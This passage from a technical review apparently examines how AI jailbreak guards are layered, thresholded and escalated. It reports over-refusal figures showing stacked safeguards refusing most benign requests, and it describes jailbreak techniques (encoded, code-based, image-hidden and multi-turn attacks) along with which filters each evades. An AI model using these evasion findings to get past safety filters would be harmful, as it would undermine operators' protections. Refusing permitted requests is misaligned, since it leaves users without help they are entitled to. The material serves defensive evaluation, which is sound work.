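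An operator could also block a request only when both layers flag it. At a correlation of 0.5, this would cut false blocks to 5.5% but raise misses to 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues tried this rule in their pipeline, which checks both the restated request and the undecoded text. Best-of-suite attack success was 76% with WildGuard and 88% with GuardReasoner-VL, compared with 61% and 71% when the guard checked only the restatement. Over-refusal was still 57% and 51%. These figures come from an earlier version of their software, so their order is more reliable than their exact values.

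### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around each of two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, and attacked them with JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviours. One safeguard was a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The others were:

- a filter for text that the target finds improbable
- a statistic that flags odd character strings
- two probes, which are simple classifiers that use the target's internal activations
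- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a defence that sends several randomly altered copies of the request and takes a vote on the answers

The probes would not be available to an operator who uses the target as a black box.

The researchers separated three questions about joint failure that are easy to confuse.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker get the same behaviours past each safeguard? | Attack each safeguard separately |
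| Do two safeguards miss the same prompt? | Send identical prompts to both |
| How often does an attacker get past the whole stack? | Attack the assembled system |

The formula above answers the second question. It doesn't apply to results from attacking each safeguard separately, because one safeguard might catch the prompt that defeats the other.

When the researchers attacked the safeguards on Vicuna separately, the fifteen pairs that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. These correlations are weak evidence of a large shared weakness, because two runs of the same attack with no safeguard correlated at 0.62. The highest pair exceeded that baseline by only 0.026, and the three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094.

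Much of the correlation arose because some behaviours are easy to elicit from the target whatever safeguards are in place. Accounting for how hard each behaviour is to elicit removed 71% of the average correlation among these pairs. The safeguards still did not fail independently, but the experiment gave no reason to blame any particular pairing.

The six pairs with the guard model had correlations of 0.01 to 0.11, which look close to independence partly because the miss rates limit how high the correlation can be. The guard missed 3% of behaviours and the improbable-text filter missed 72%, and at those rates the correlation can't exceed about 0.11. This pair reached that maximum, because practically every behaviour that got past the guard also got past the filter. A tester who reports a low correlation should therefore also report the highest value the two miss rates allow.

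For the second question, the researchers sent the same 800 attack prompts through each safeguard on Vicuna. The improbable-text filter and one of the probes blocked none of them, so their misses matched perfectly. Two other safeguards blocked 7 and 30, and the guard model blocked 786. The researchers also ran the prompts with no safeguard, which showed that the first four safeguards changed almost nothing. The correlations among those four could not have shown this.

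A high block rate can be just as uninformative. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

The guard model provided most of the protection, cutting the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but it let through 19% of attempts under the second. The first attack puts stock sentences in front of the harmful request and leaves its wording intact. In the second, a language model rewrites the request, sometimes into something the guard classifies as benign. With the guard in place, 55 attempts succeeded only under the second attack and 6 only under the first. Every other safeguard let through far fewer attempts under the second attack than under the first, which had a much larger search budget. A miss rate measured under one attack therefore can't be used in the formula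 for another.

### Attacking the assembled stack

With all seven safeguards in place on Vicuna, attacks succeeded on 2.3% of behaviours, compared with 3.0% with the guard model alone. This difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without the guard model.

They first predicted the attack success rate against the full stack by counting the behaviours on which all six safeguards had failed separately, which gave 47%. When they attacked the stack itself, the success rate was 57.3%. The best single safeguard allowed 64.7%, so adding the other five lowered the rate by about 7 points. They also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

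Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions among the safeguards. For pairs of safeguards, random variation between attack runs could explain most of the gap. With no safeguard, a single run succeeds on 74% of behaviours. If the results of two such runs had a correlation of 0.62, both runs would succeed on only about 67%. A tester who treated the two runs as tests of two different safeguards would therefore predict a 67% success rate against the combination, but the actual rate would still be 74% because there are no safeguards. Three of the four real pairs show almost the same pattern, with predicted rates of 65% to 67% and measured rates of 72% to 76%.

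Whatever the cause, the separate results made the stack look safer than it was. The same happened on Llama-2, where the predicted rate for the six safeguards was 1.3% and the measured rate was 6.3%. The best single safeguard there allowed 5.3%, so using all six had no measurable advantage.

The false refusals are harder to explain by luck. On JailbreakBench's 100 benign requests, Vicuna refused 8% by itself and 26% behind the guard model. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60% of the requests between them, which was the prediction for the full stack. Independent refusals would have covered 81%, so the safeguards' refusals overlapped considerably. But the full stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone, and it did so in all three repetitions.

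Two of the seven safeguards change the request or its context before the target answers. The system prompt makes the target more cautious, and the voting defence then sends it damaged copies of the request. Together they apparently cause refusals that neither causes alone. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, but the assembled stack refused 398 (99.5%).

Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model raised over-refusal on the JailbreakBench requests from 26% to 83% and did not measurably improve security. This is evidence against adding safeguards without testing them, though an operator could build a better combination than this one, which included two weak probes and a blunt system prompt.

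### What carries over to encoded requests

None of these attacks used encodings or images, and both targets are small, old models, so the percentages don't carry over to encoded or multimodal attacks on newer, larger models. The formula still applies, and it is still necessary to include a test with no safeguard and to attack the combined safeguards as a whole.

A test of prepared encoded requests is simpler in one respect, because every guard can receive exactly the same requests. The tester can record two guards' verdicts and directly count the requests both missed, without the noise that a separate search against each guard would add.

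Encoding can also make the requests that guards miss overlap more completely than in any case Alotaibi and Ahmed explained. A text-only guard, whatever its training data or policy, misses a request that appears only in an image, so a second text-only guard from another company would miss it too. The second layer needs different input, such as the image, its transcription or the target's answer.

### Stacking two kinds of defence

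Zhang and colleagues found that two defences had largely different weaknesses. Their pipeline with WildGuard did little against the code-based attack, while SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases requests, did nothing about images.

They placed the pipeline first and let SemanticSmooth answer whatever passed. The target was Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| First layer | Attack success: first layer alone | Attack success: with SemanticSmooth | Over-refusal: with SemanticSmooth |
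|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard with decoding | 72% | 55% | 64% |
| WildGuard with decoding and re-screening | 43% | 30% | 84% |

The 30% is lower than the result for any single pipeline in the study. Adding SemanticSmooth left over-refusal essentially unchanged in both rows, so the high over-refusal came from the first layer.

Two defences that each fail to protect a behaviour alone can still protect it together. For example, if an attacker can elicit the behaviour through the pipeline only with code, and through SemanticSmooth only with an image, neither format gets past both. A tester who has kept the result for every pair of attack and behaviour can look for such cases before combining the defences.

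The evidence for the 30% is fairly weak. Adding SemanticSmooth to the re-screening pipeline protected 24 behaviours but exposed 11 others, which gives a p-value of 0.04 without correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence is stronger for adding it to the pipeline without re-screening, which protected 25 behaviours and exposed 8 (p = 0.005). SemanticSmooth can expose new behaviours because, unlike a pure veto, it changes the wording that the target answers. Results also vary between runs.

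An earlier version of this test made the stack look safer, reporting 21% instead of 30%, because SemanticSmooth's internal judge had access to the unencoded request. The same leak affected the baseline tests described earlier.

The stack also requires about five extra calls to the target model for each request that passes the first layer. It has been tested with only one guard and one target, and no separate group has repeated the test. Llama Guard 3 is an obvious guard to try next because its over-refusal rate with re-screening was 35.5% on the same target, though its attack success rate was higher, at 49%.

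### Ten attacks against six filters

More reassuringly, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested could be detected by at least one input or output filter.

Their ten attacks all used text. AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, Adaptive and AdvPrompter search automatically for a prompt that works. DeepInception uses nested fiction, ReNeLLM rewrites the request and places it in another task, and DrAttack splits the request into parts. CodeChameleon turns the request into a programming task, and Crescendo spreads it over several turns of conversation. The targets were five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two versions of GPT-4.

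The table shows how often each of six filters, tested separately, flagged 417 plain harmful requests and 417 benign ones on matching topics. It also lists each filter's average time per sample.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |
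| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

PromptGuard and InjecGuard are classifiers for malicious prompts, GradSafe examines the gradients a prompt produces in a language model, and o3 is a general reasoning model from OpenAI. The paper's text gives the same times in milliseconds, but seconds are much more plausible for a reasoning model.

PromptGuard flagged every benign request, so the attacks it caught don't show that it can tell attacks from benign requests. Without it, the main finding depends mostly on o3, which let through fewer than 10% of the samples from each attack. That is a strong result, but its 14% false-alarm rate and about seven seconds per sample would be too much for many products.

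Even if at least one filter catches each attack, running all the filters together also combines their false alarms. Without PromptGuard, blocking every request that any of the other five flagged would still stop between 14% and 43% of benign requests, depending on how much the false alarms overlapped. If the false alarms were independent, the figure would be about 36%.

Xin and colleagues asked whether each attack has a filter that catches it, while Zhang and colleagues asked whether each harmful behaviour has an attack that gets past a given guard. The answer to both questions can be yes for the same system. An operator who has to choose a guard before knowing which attack will come is in the situation Zhang and colleagues studied.

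The studies also used different attacks. Most of Xin and colleagues' attacks were built to overcome the target's own training, not to deceive a filter, and many leave the harmful aim in readable English. The guard model in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* also blocked at least 96% of the fluent prompts from the first attack, so the studies agree reasonably well on attacks of this kind.

The code-based attack is the closest to the encodings in *Blind, Not Weak*, and the filters' detection rates on it varied widely. Of the prompts sent to GPT-4o, GradSafe flagged none, OpenAI's moderation service 10%, Llama Guard 39% and o3 97%. InjecGuard flagged all of them but only 47% of harmful requests in plain text, so it was probably reacting to the code format. The study included no benign requests in code form, so InjecGuard's 6% false alarm rate can't rule this out.

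### Screening the answer

Xin and colleagues also screened the target's responses, which the guards in *Blind, Not Weak* never did. To answer an encoded request, the target has to decode it, and it often responds in ordinary words. An output guard can then recognise the harm without decoding anything.

The table compares the code-based attack with the multi-turn one. "Harmful answers" is the share of attempts that a GPT-4 judge considered successful.

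| Attack and target | Harmful answers | OpenAI's service: inputs flagged | OpenAI's service: outputs flagged | Llama Guard: inputs flagged | Llama Guard: outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-based, GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 1% | 53% | 39% | 77% |
| Code-based, GPT-4o | 71% | 10% | 59% | 39% | 85% |
| Multi-turn, GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | 76% | 17% | 96% | 14% |
| Multi-turn, GPT-4o | 43% | 76% | 10% | 95% | 11% |

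For the code-based attack, OpenAI's service flagged almost none of the inputs to GPT-4 Turbo but 53% of the outputs, close to the share of harmful answers. For the multi-turn attack, however, both filters flagged most of the inputs but few of the outputs, and fewer than the judge rated harmful. An output guard is therefore more useful alongside an input guard than in place of one.

The formula can be applied to these figures. On GPT-4o, Llama Guard failed to flag 61% of the code-based inputs and 15% of the outputs. If those failures were independent, about 9% of attempts would pass both checks. The study measured 13%, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. The same classifier can apparently provide two fairly different layers when one receives the request and the other the answer. (The 13% overstates the danger, because it includes refusals and harmless answers that no filter needed to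 stop.)

Llama Guard also flagged 77% of GPT-4 Turbo's outputs, while the judge rated only 54% as harmful. Some answers may have repeated the harmful request without fulfilling it. The guard could also flag answers to programmers who work with unusual but harmless code, which is another reason to test benign requests in the attack's format. An output guard loses its advantage if it can't interpret the form of the answer.

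An output guard also adds delay. An input guard can stop a request before the target processes it, but an output guard has to wait for an answer, and the operator pays to generate the answers the guard blocks.

The delay is most noticeable in products that stream words as the target produces them. Suppose an answer starts to appear after half a second and takes twelve seconds to finish. If the guard must screen the complete answer first, the user waits more than twelve seconds to read the first word. With o3 as the guard, the wait could approach twenty seconds.

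The operator can instead screen the answer in sections and release each one after its check. This shortens the initial wait, but the guard runs several times and has to classify incomplete text. Instructions that look harmless in one section may become recognisable as harmful only in the next, after the user has read the first. An operator could reasonably stream ordinary answers this way and delay release until the full answer has been checked only where a partial answer would already do serious harm.

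### Combining defences inside the target

Some defences change how the target itself responds, and an operator who controls the target or its system prompt can combine these too. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 28 such methods and combinations on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. The study excluded external guards.

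They asked the model whether it would refuse each request and measured the probability it gave to refusing. They then sorted the defences by how that probability changed:

- A safety shift makes the model more likely to refuse harmful and benign requests alike. Safety reminders in the system prompt and additional safety training mostly worked this way.
- Harmfulness discrimination widens the difference between the two. Methods that rework the query, for example by adding a caption of the image, mostly had this effect.

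Combining two methods that increase caution made the model refuse more of everything. Combining methods that improve the distinction between harmful and benign requests made it more willing to answer benign ones. Pairing one of each gave the best balance, raising the refusal probability for harmful requests while keeping it level or lowering it for benign ones. This suggests that an operator whose guard already blocks too much should add a method that improves the distinction, since one that increases caution would make the guard block even more.

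The results for the model's actual answers are less clear. The table shows results for some individual methods on the 13-billion-parameter version with MOSSBench. The last column is the share of harmful requests defended against minus the share of benign requests left unanswered, which approximates the harm gap.

| Defence | Harmful requests defended | Benign requests answered | Approximate harm gap |
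|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 96% | 26 points |
| Safety demonstrations in the prompt | 52% | 92% | 44 points |
| Safety fine-tuning | 49% | 88% | 37 points |
| Caption in place of the image | 45% | 89% | 34 points |
| Analysis of the user's intention | 26% | 97% | 23 points |

The demonstrations and the fine-tuning, both classed as safety shifts, had larger gaps than either method of reworking the query. A defence's effect on the model's stated tendency to refuse may therefore poorly predict its effect on real answers. Long and colleagues also found that the undefended model rarely refused harmful requests, so even a general increase in caution could help a lot. On a target like InternVL3-8B, which already refused most of OR-Bench-Hard's benign requests without a guard, the same increase could have a much greater downside.

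## Choosing thresholds and deciding which requests get stricter checks

Lowering a guard's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. To choose a threshold, an operator has to decide how many harmless requests it is willing to block to stop one attack.

### The cost rule

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Let F be the cost of blocking a harmless request and M the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Letting the request through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost is pM. Blocking is therefore cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

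p > F / (F + M).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a 2001 paper by Elkan, is a standard reference for decisions of this kind. The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false block. If a miss is 5 times as bad, the operator should block any request with more than a 1/6 chance of being harmful. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. About 999 of every 1,000 requests that only just qualify for blocking will then be harmless.

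The formula is easy to get slightly wrong. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, gives a threshold of 1/5 for costs of 1 and 5. That threshold is right for the odds, p/(1 − p), but not for the probability p. The error matters little when a miss is much worse than a false block, but with equal costs it would give a threshold of 1, and the guard would block nothing.

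According to the same documentation, the rule needs a calibrated model and representative data. A guard is calibrated if its scores match how often requests are harmful, so that 20% of the requests it scores at 0.2 are harmful. Calibration on a test set doesn't carry over to a service where attacks are much rarer. Suppose half the requests in the test set were harmful, and the guard gives a new request a score of 0.99. On the test set, the odds of harm would be 99 to 1. If only one request in 10,000 on the real service is an attack, the operator must multiply those odds by 1/9,999, which gives a probability of about 1%. Blocking is still right if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, but not if it is only as bad as 10. The correction is valid only if the harmless requests in the test set resemble those on the service.

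F and M are hard to estimate. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guard adapted to one local language setting, reports from deployment experience that false positives can substantially degrade user experience and increase maintenance costs. M varies even more, since missing a request for weapons instructions can do far more damage than missing a request for an insult. If a guard scores each category of harm separately, the operator can set a threshold for each.

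The format of an attack can also affect M, because a target that has to work around a disguise may give worse answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, by testing two disguises on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with the other. The large difference between the two suggests that an operator shouldn't count on disguised answers being useless.

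### False blocks in a million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them attacks, and its guard catches 90% of the attacks. The table compares two false-positive rates.

| | 5% false-positive rate | 0.05% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 90 | 90 |
| Benign requests blocked | 49,995 | 500 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 0.18% | 15% |
| Benign requests blocked per attack stopped | 556 | 5.6 |

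The last row applies the cost rule to the guard as a whole. At a 5% false-positive rate, using the guard is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 556 false blocks. At 0.05%, it is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about 6. An operator whose guard returns only a verdict can still make this calculation, although it has no score to adjust. (*TWGuard* describes guards built on language models as having a fixed threshold for this reason, and it estimates a probability for each item so that the threshold can vary.)

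The calculation can also compare two guards. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three guards on clinical questions. A small Llama Guard model and ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the benign ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma, so ShieldGemma was clearly better. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 0.1% of benign questions but only 46% of harmful ones.

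Whether ShieldGemma is better than OpenAI's service depends on how common attacks are. If one question in 10,000 is an attack, ShieldGemma stops about 52 more attacks per million questions but blocks about 12,000 more benign questions, or 231 for each extra attack stopped. If one in 100 is an attack, it stops about 5,200 more per million and again blocks about 12,000 more benign questions, or 2.3 for each extra attack stopped. An operator who considers one missed attack as bad as 100 false blocks would do better with OpenAI's service in the first case and ShieldGemma in the second.

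Some common ways of choosing a threshold ignore both the base rate of attacks and how bad each kind of error is. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the Youden index, which selects the threshold that maximizes the share of harmful items caught plus the share of benign items passed. Suppose one threshold catches 90% of attacks with a 5% false-positive rate, and another catches 80% with a 0.05% rate. The first scores higher on the index (1.85 against 1.7995). On the service with 100 attacks per million requests, the first threshold stops 10 more attacks but blocks about 49,500 more benign requests, nearly 5,000 for each extra attack stopped. The index gives the best threshold for this service only if missing an attack is 9,999 times as bad as blocking a benign request.

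The same paper describes a stricter alternative that sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the guard catches every harmful example in that dataset. But a single harmful example with a very low score can lower the threshold for every request, and the guarantee doesn't cover new attacks.

An operator who can't quantify the harm from a missed jailbreak can set a limit on false positives instead. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first of Anthropic's two papers on these guards, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried combinations of thresholds for an input guard and an output guard. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The system could flag at most 5% of single-turn requests in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It could raise the flag rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's longer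 conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench.

### Borderline benchmarks and ordinary traffic

Most requests look nothing like the borderline ones in over-refusal benchmarks. A guard's overall false-positive rate is the average of its rates on borderline and other requests, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a guard wrongly blocks 50% of borderline requests and 0.1% of the rest. If 1% of traffic is borderline, the overall rate is about 0.6%. At a security company where 20% of traffic is borderline, it would be about 10%. The benchmark provides only the 50% figure, so the operator has to use its own traffic to measure the share of borderline requests and the false-positive rate on the others.

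*PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, reports results for several guards on both kinds of request, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows the percentage of requests each guard flagged. Alpaca is a set of machine-written everyday instructions.

| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.07 | 8.64 | 0.62 | 5.47 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 10.46 | 4.50 | 0.39 | 9.95 |
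| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 10.32 |
| Qwen3Guard, standard version | 12.88 | 7.71 | 0.43 | 13.02 |
| PolyGuard | 3.82 | 8.72 | 0.55 | 14.98 |
| PGuard, one version | 10.06 | 2.18 | 0.24 | 7.43 |

YuFeng-XGuard flagged 0.30% of OR-Bench, by far the lowest rate, but 10.32% of WildChat. WildGuard had one of the highest rates on OR-Bench and the lowest on WildChat. OR-Bench results would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a guard for WildChat's users.

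Flag rates also differed between the two ordinary sets. Every guard flagged less than 1% of Alpaca, but between 5% and 15% of WildChat. This may be partly because people ask real chatbots for harmful things. Any such requests left in the WildChat sample count as false positives, even though the guards were right to flag them. Alpaca, by contrast, is probably tidier than any real traffic.

The choice of borderline requests also affects the measured refusal rate. WildGuard flagged 8.64% of OR-Bench, but Zhang and colleagues found in *Blind, Not Weak* that WildGuard and the target Qwen2.5-VL-7B together refused 79% of text requests from OR-Bench's harder subset. The target alone refused about a quarter of that subset, so most of the difference comes from the harder requests rather than the target's own refusals.

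PGuard reads the target's internal activations, so an operator with only black-box access to the target couldn't use it. On three sets of ordinary requests with images, its versions flagged an average of 0.11% to 0.60%, compared with 0.47% for Llama Guard 4, a separate guard. A low false-positive rate doesn't show that a guard catches harmful requests, because a guard that flags very little will have a low rate on any traffic. On harmful requests with images, Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 of only 0.47, compared with 0.74 for the best version of PGuard.

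### Refusals in production

Anthropic has published refusal rates from its own traffic for guards that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested was very secure. They estimate that 183 people actively attacked it, for more than 3,000 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

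The researchers then expanded the list of permitted topics used to generate training data, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. With the same scope as before, the new guards refused about 1.74% of production traffic. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 conversations. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. This version reduced the success rate of a varied set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

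The 2026 paper compares four designs. The previous generation has separate guards for the request and the answer. An exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the request, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. The two-stage version runs a low-compute classifier on everything and a more accurate one on whatever the first flags. The production version replaces the first classifier with a probe on the target's internal activations.

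| Design | Compute cost, relative to last generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

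The 0.05% refusal rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% for the last generation in the table. The paper calls it a large improvement on the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but that comparison is less direct because the 0.38% is an increase over the unguarded model's refusals, measured on conversations with a different guard. The production version also refused more traffic than the exchange and two-stage designs, and its main advantage is that it costs less to run.

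The robustness figures are uncertain, partly because the production version's rate comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. The upper end of its 95% interval is about 0.028 per thousand, above the previous generation's rate of 0.0187. The target models, questions and bounties also changed between tests. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found attacks on the two-stage version that worked on all the questions, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

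Anthropic ran both studies on its own products, and the guards cover a narrow set of topics. A guard that also had to screen for fraud, harassment and general help with crime would probably refuse more. The 0.05% figure also averages over all users. If one request in 10,000 were a harmless question in a cipher and the guard blocked all of them, this would add only 0.01 percentage points to that figure. This is realistic, because Sharma and colleagues trained their input guard to block attempts to set up coded communication.

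### Escalation to a second guard

An operator with only black-box access can still use two external guards in stages, with the first checking every request and passing some to the second. If the first guard costs a third as much to run as the second and passes on 10% of requests, the two stages together cost 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, as much as running the second guard on every request. Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage design had about these proportions.

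The cost rule gives the first guard a much lower threshold than the second, because a false alarm at the first stage leads only to an extra check and a short delay. The production version escalated about 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. A false-positive rate of several percent is fine for a guard that only escalates exchanges, but too high for one that blocks them.

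A second guard that reviews only what the first one flags can't catch an attack that the first one passes. If the first catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the pair catches about 90%. *PGuard* includes a test of this arrangement, with a separate reasoning model reviewing whatever PGuard flagged. PGuard flagged 0.215% of the target model's answers to ordinary Alpaca requests, and the reviewer cleared about three-quarters of them, leaving 0.056% blocked. The overall score on a jailbreak benchmark rose from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely because there were fewer false alarms.

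A lightweight text-only guard is therefore a poor first check for encoded attacks, because requests hidden in images would never reach the more capable guard behind it.

### An unrelated image that triggers a check

Operators can apply stricter checks without adding a second guard, for example by re-screening requests. Re-screening increased over-refusal with every guard, so an operator might want to use it only on suspicious requests. The evidence on applying stricter checks selectively comes from an unusual experiment.

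In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) attached an irrelevant image to encoded text requests. The preprint shares authors with *Blind, Not Weak*, but its main tests use five commercial vision-language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most are small or inexpensive versions, and Google deprecated one during the project. The researchers sent each model 100 harmful requests written as code and 100 written in formal logic.

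The defence was ECSO, the self-check described earlier, which has almost no effect on text-only requests. Code-based attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 83% of the time with or without ECSO. When the researchers attached the irrelevant image, the rate with ECSO fell 73 points to 10%. The drop was at least 20 points in eight of the ten combinations of model and attack.

Without ECSO, the image changed attack success by no more than 9 points, so the image alone was not responsible. Its content also made little difference. With the same model and attack, success was 14% with a blank white square and 12% with a photograph. The researchers attribute the effect to ECSO running its extra check whenever an image is present, whatever the image shows. They can't inspect the commercial models' systems to confirm this, but they found the same pattern on three open models running without any vendor's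 filter. The effect was strong on two of these and weak on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where attack success dropped by 13 and 7 points.

Attaching the image to every request would be a bad policy. The table shows how many of JailbreakBench's 100 benign requests each model refused.

| Model | Text only, no defence | With image, no defence | With image and ECSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 79 | 81 |
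| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 21 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 78 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 62 | 63 |

The image caused nearly all of the added refusals, and ECSO caused few. The blank-image results in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, a paper by a different group, also suggest this. An operator could therefore try running ECSO's check on suspicious text without an image. This might keep most of the protection and avoid most of the added refusals, but the researchers didn't test it.

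### Gating by a detector

The researchers next attached the image only when a detector, a small OpenAI model, flagged the request as encoded or obfuscated.

The effect of this gating is easy to predict. Let r be the detector's recall, the share of attacks on which it fires. Let A₀ be the attack success rate under normal treatment and A₁ the rate under the stricter one. If the detector is equally likely to fire on attacks that would succeed and attacks that would fail, the gated system's attack success rate is

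A = (1 − r)A₀ + rA₁.

For formal-logic attacks on GPT-4o mini, A₀ was 59% and A₁ was 4%. The detector classified only 12% to 16% of formal-logic requests as encoded, so the formula predicts an attack success rate of about 50% to 52%. The measured rate was 53%. For the two Gemini models in this test, the measured rates were 1 to 4 percentage points below the predictions. With 100 requests per test, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

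The detector flagged essentially all the code-based attacks, and on those attacks the gated system did as well as one that always attached the image. On GPT-4o mini, attack success fell from 76% to 7%.

The same formula works for benign refusals, with the detector's false-positive rate in place of r. The detector flagged at most 1% of the benign requests. In this run, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 11% of benign requests normally and 77% when the image was always present. The formula therefore predicts a refusal rate of no more than 11.7% with the detector, and the measured rate was 11%.

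An operator can also rearrange the formula to find the required recall, (A₀ − A)/(A₀ − A₁). To reduce the success rate of formal-logic attacks on GPT-4o mini from 59% to 20%, the detector would have to flag 71% of them, about five times as many as it did.

The formula applies to one attack format at a time. Across both formats, the limits described earlier imply that best-of-suite attack success on GPT-4o mini is between 7% and 11% when the image is always attached, but between 53% and 60% with gating. The almost perfect detection of code therefore gave little protection against an attacker who could switch to formal logic.

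All the benign requests in this test were in plain text. A detector that recognises encoding should also flag harmless encoded requests, which would then get the stricter check. Gating therefore shifts that check's wrongful refusals onto people who use unusual formats. If 2% of benign users wrote in such a format and the system refused 77% of their requests, overall refusals would rise by only about 1.3 points, but the service would be nearly useless to those users.

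Attackers can also adapt to the extra check. In a test with 50 requests on GPT-4o mini, the better of two adapted attacks raised the attack success rate on code from 6% to 24%, compared with 78% without the defence. Many of these successes were program outlines with little harmful content. Judges disagreed about such answers, and their attack success rates for the same code responses differed by a factor of two to four.

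### Alternatives to refusal

A guard's verdict can lead to responses other than refusal. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces an open multilingual guard, lists logging, routing and escalation alongside allowing and blocking. A milder response inconveniences a harmless user less, so the operator can use it at a lower probability of harm.

A fallback model is one example. As described earlier, Anthropic lets operators retry a declined request on a different model. Suppose a false block costs 1 unit and a miss costs 1,000. Sending a harmless request to a less capable model costs 0.1, because the answer is a little worse. Sending it a harmful one costs 200, because the answer is less useful to the attacker. These costs are invented. The cheapest choice is then as follows:

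| Probability of harm | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0125% | Answer normally |
| 0.0125% to 0.45% | Use the fallback model |
| Above 0.45% | Block |

Without the fallback, the operator would block everything above 0.1%. Adding it reduces blocking and gives some protection against requests the operator would otherwise answer normally. This depends on the fallback being safer against the same attacks. A smaller model may be unable to decode an encoding, which makes it safe but useless for honest questions in that format. Or it may decode the encoding but have weaker refusal training. The operator should run the attack suite on the fallback before relying on it.

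Verifying users can change the probability that a request with a given score is harmful. An operator could ask security researchers or chemists to prove who they are, then apply a looser threshold to their accounts. If one request in 10,000 from the public is an attack but only one in 100,000 from verified users, the request that scored 0.99 in the earlier example would have a 0.1% chance of being harmful instead of 1%. This helps people whose legitimate work a guard might flag. But verification takes time, excludes people with no institution to vouch for them, and fails if an attacker gains access to a verified account.

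Human review is practical only when a guard flags few requests. At two minutes each, reviewing the 50,085 requests flagged at a 5% false-positive rate would take almost 1,700 hours, while reviewing the 590 flagged at 0.05% would take about 20 hours. A person also can't review a chat message while its sender waits, so human review suits appeals and account decisions better than decisions about single requests.

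Reviewers may work faster with an explanation of the guard's verdict, but writing one for every request is slow. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guard trained to produce its full reasoning only when someone asks for it. When processing one request at a time, it was 19.4 times as fast as the model it learned from, which always writes out its reasoning. The explanations warrant some caution because the guard generates them after the verdict, and they may not match what led to it.

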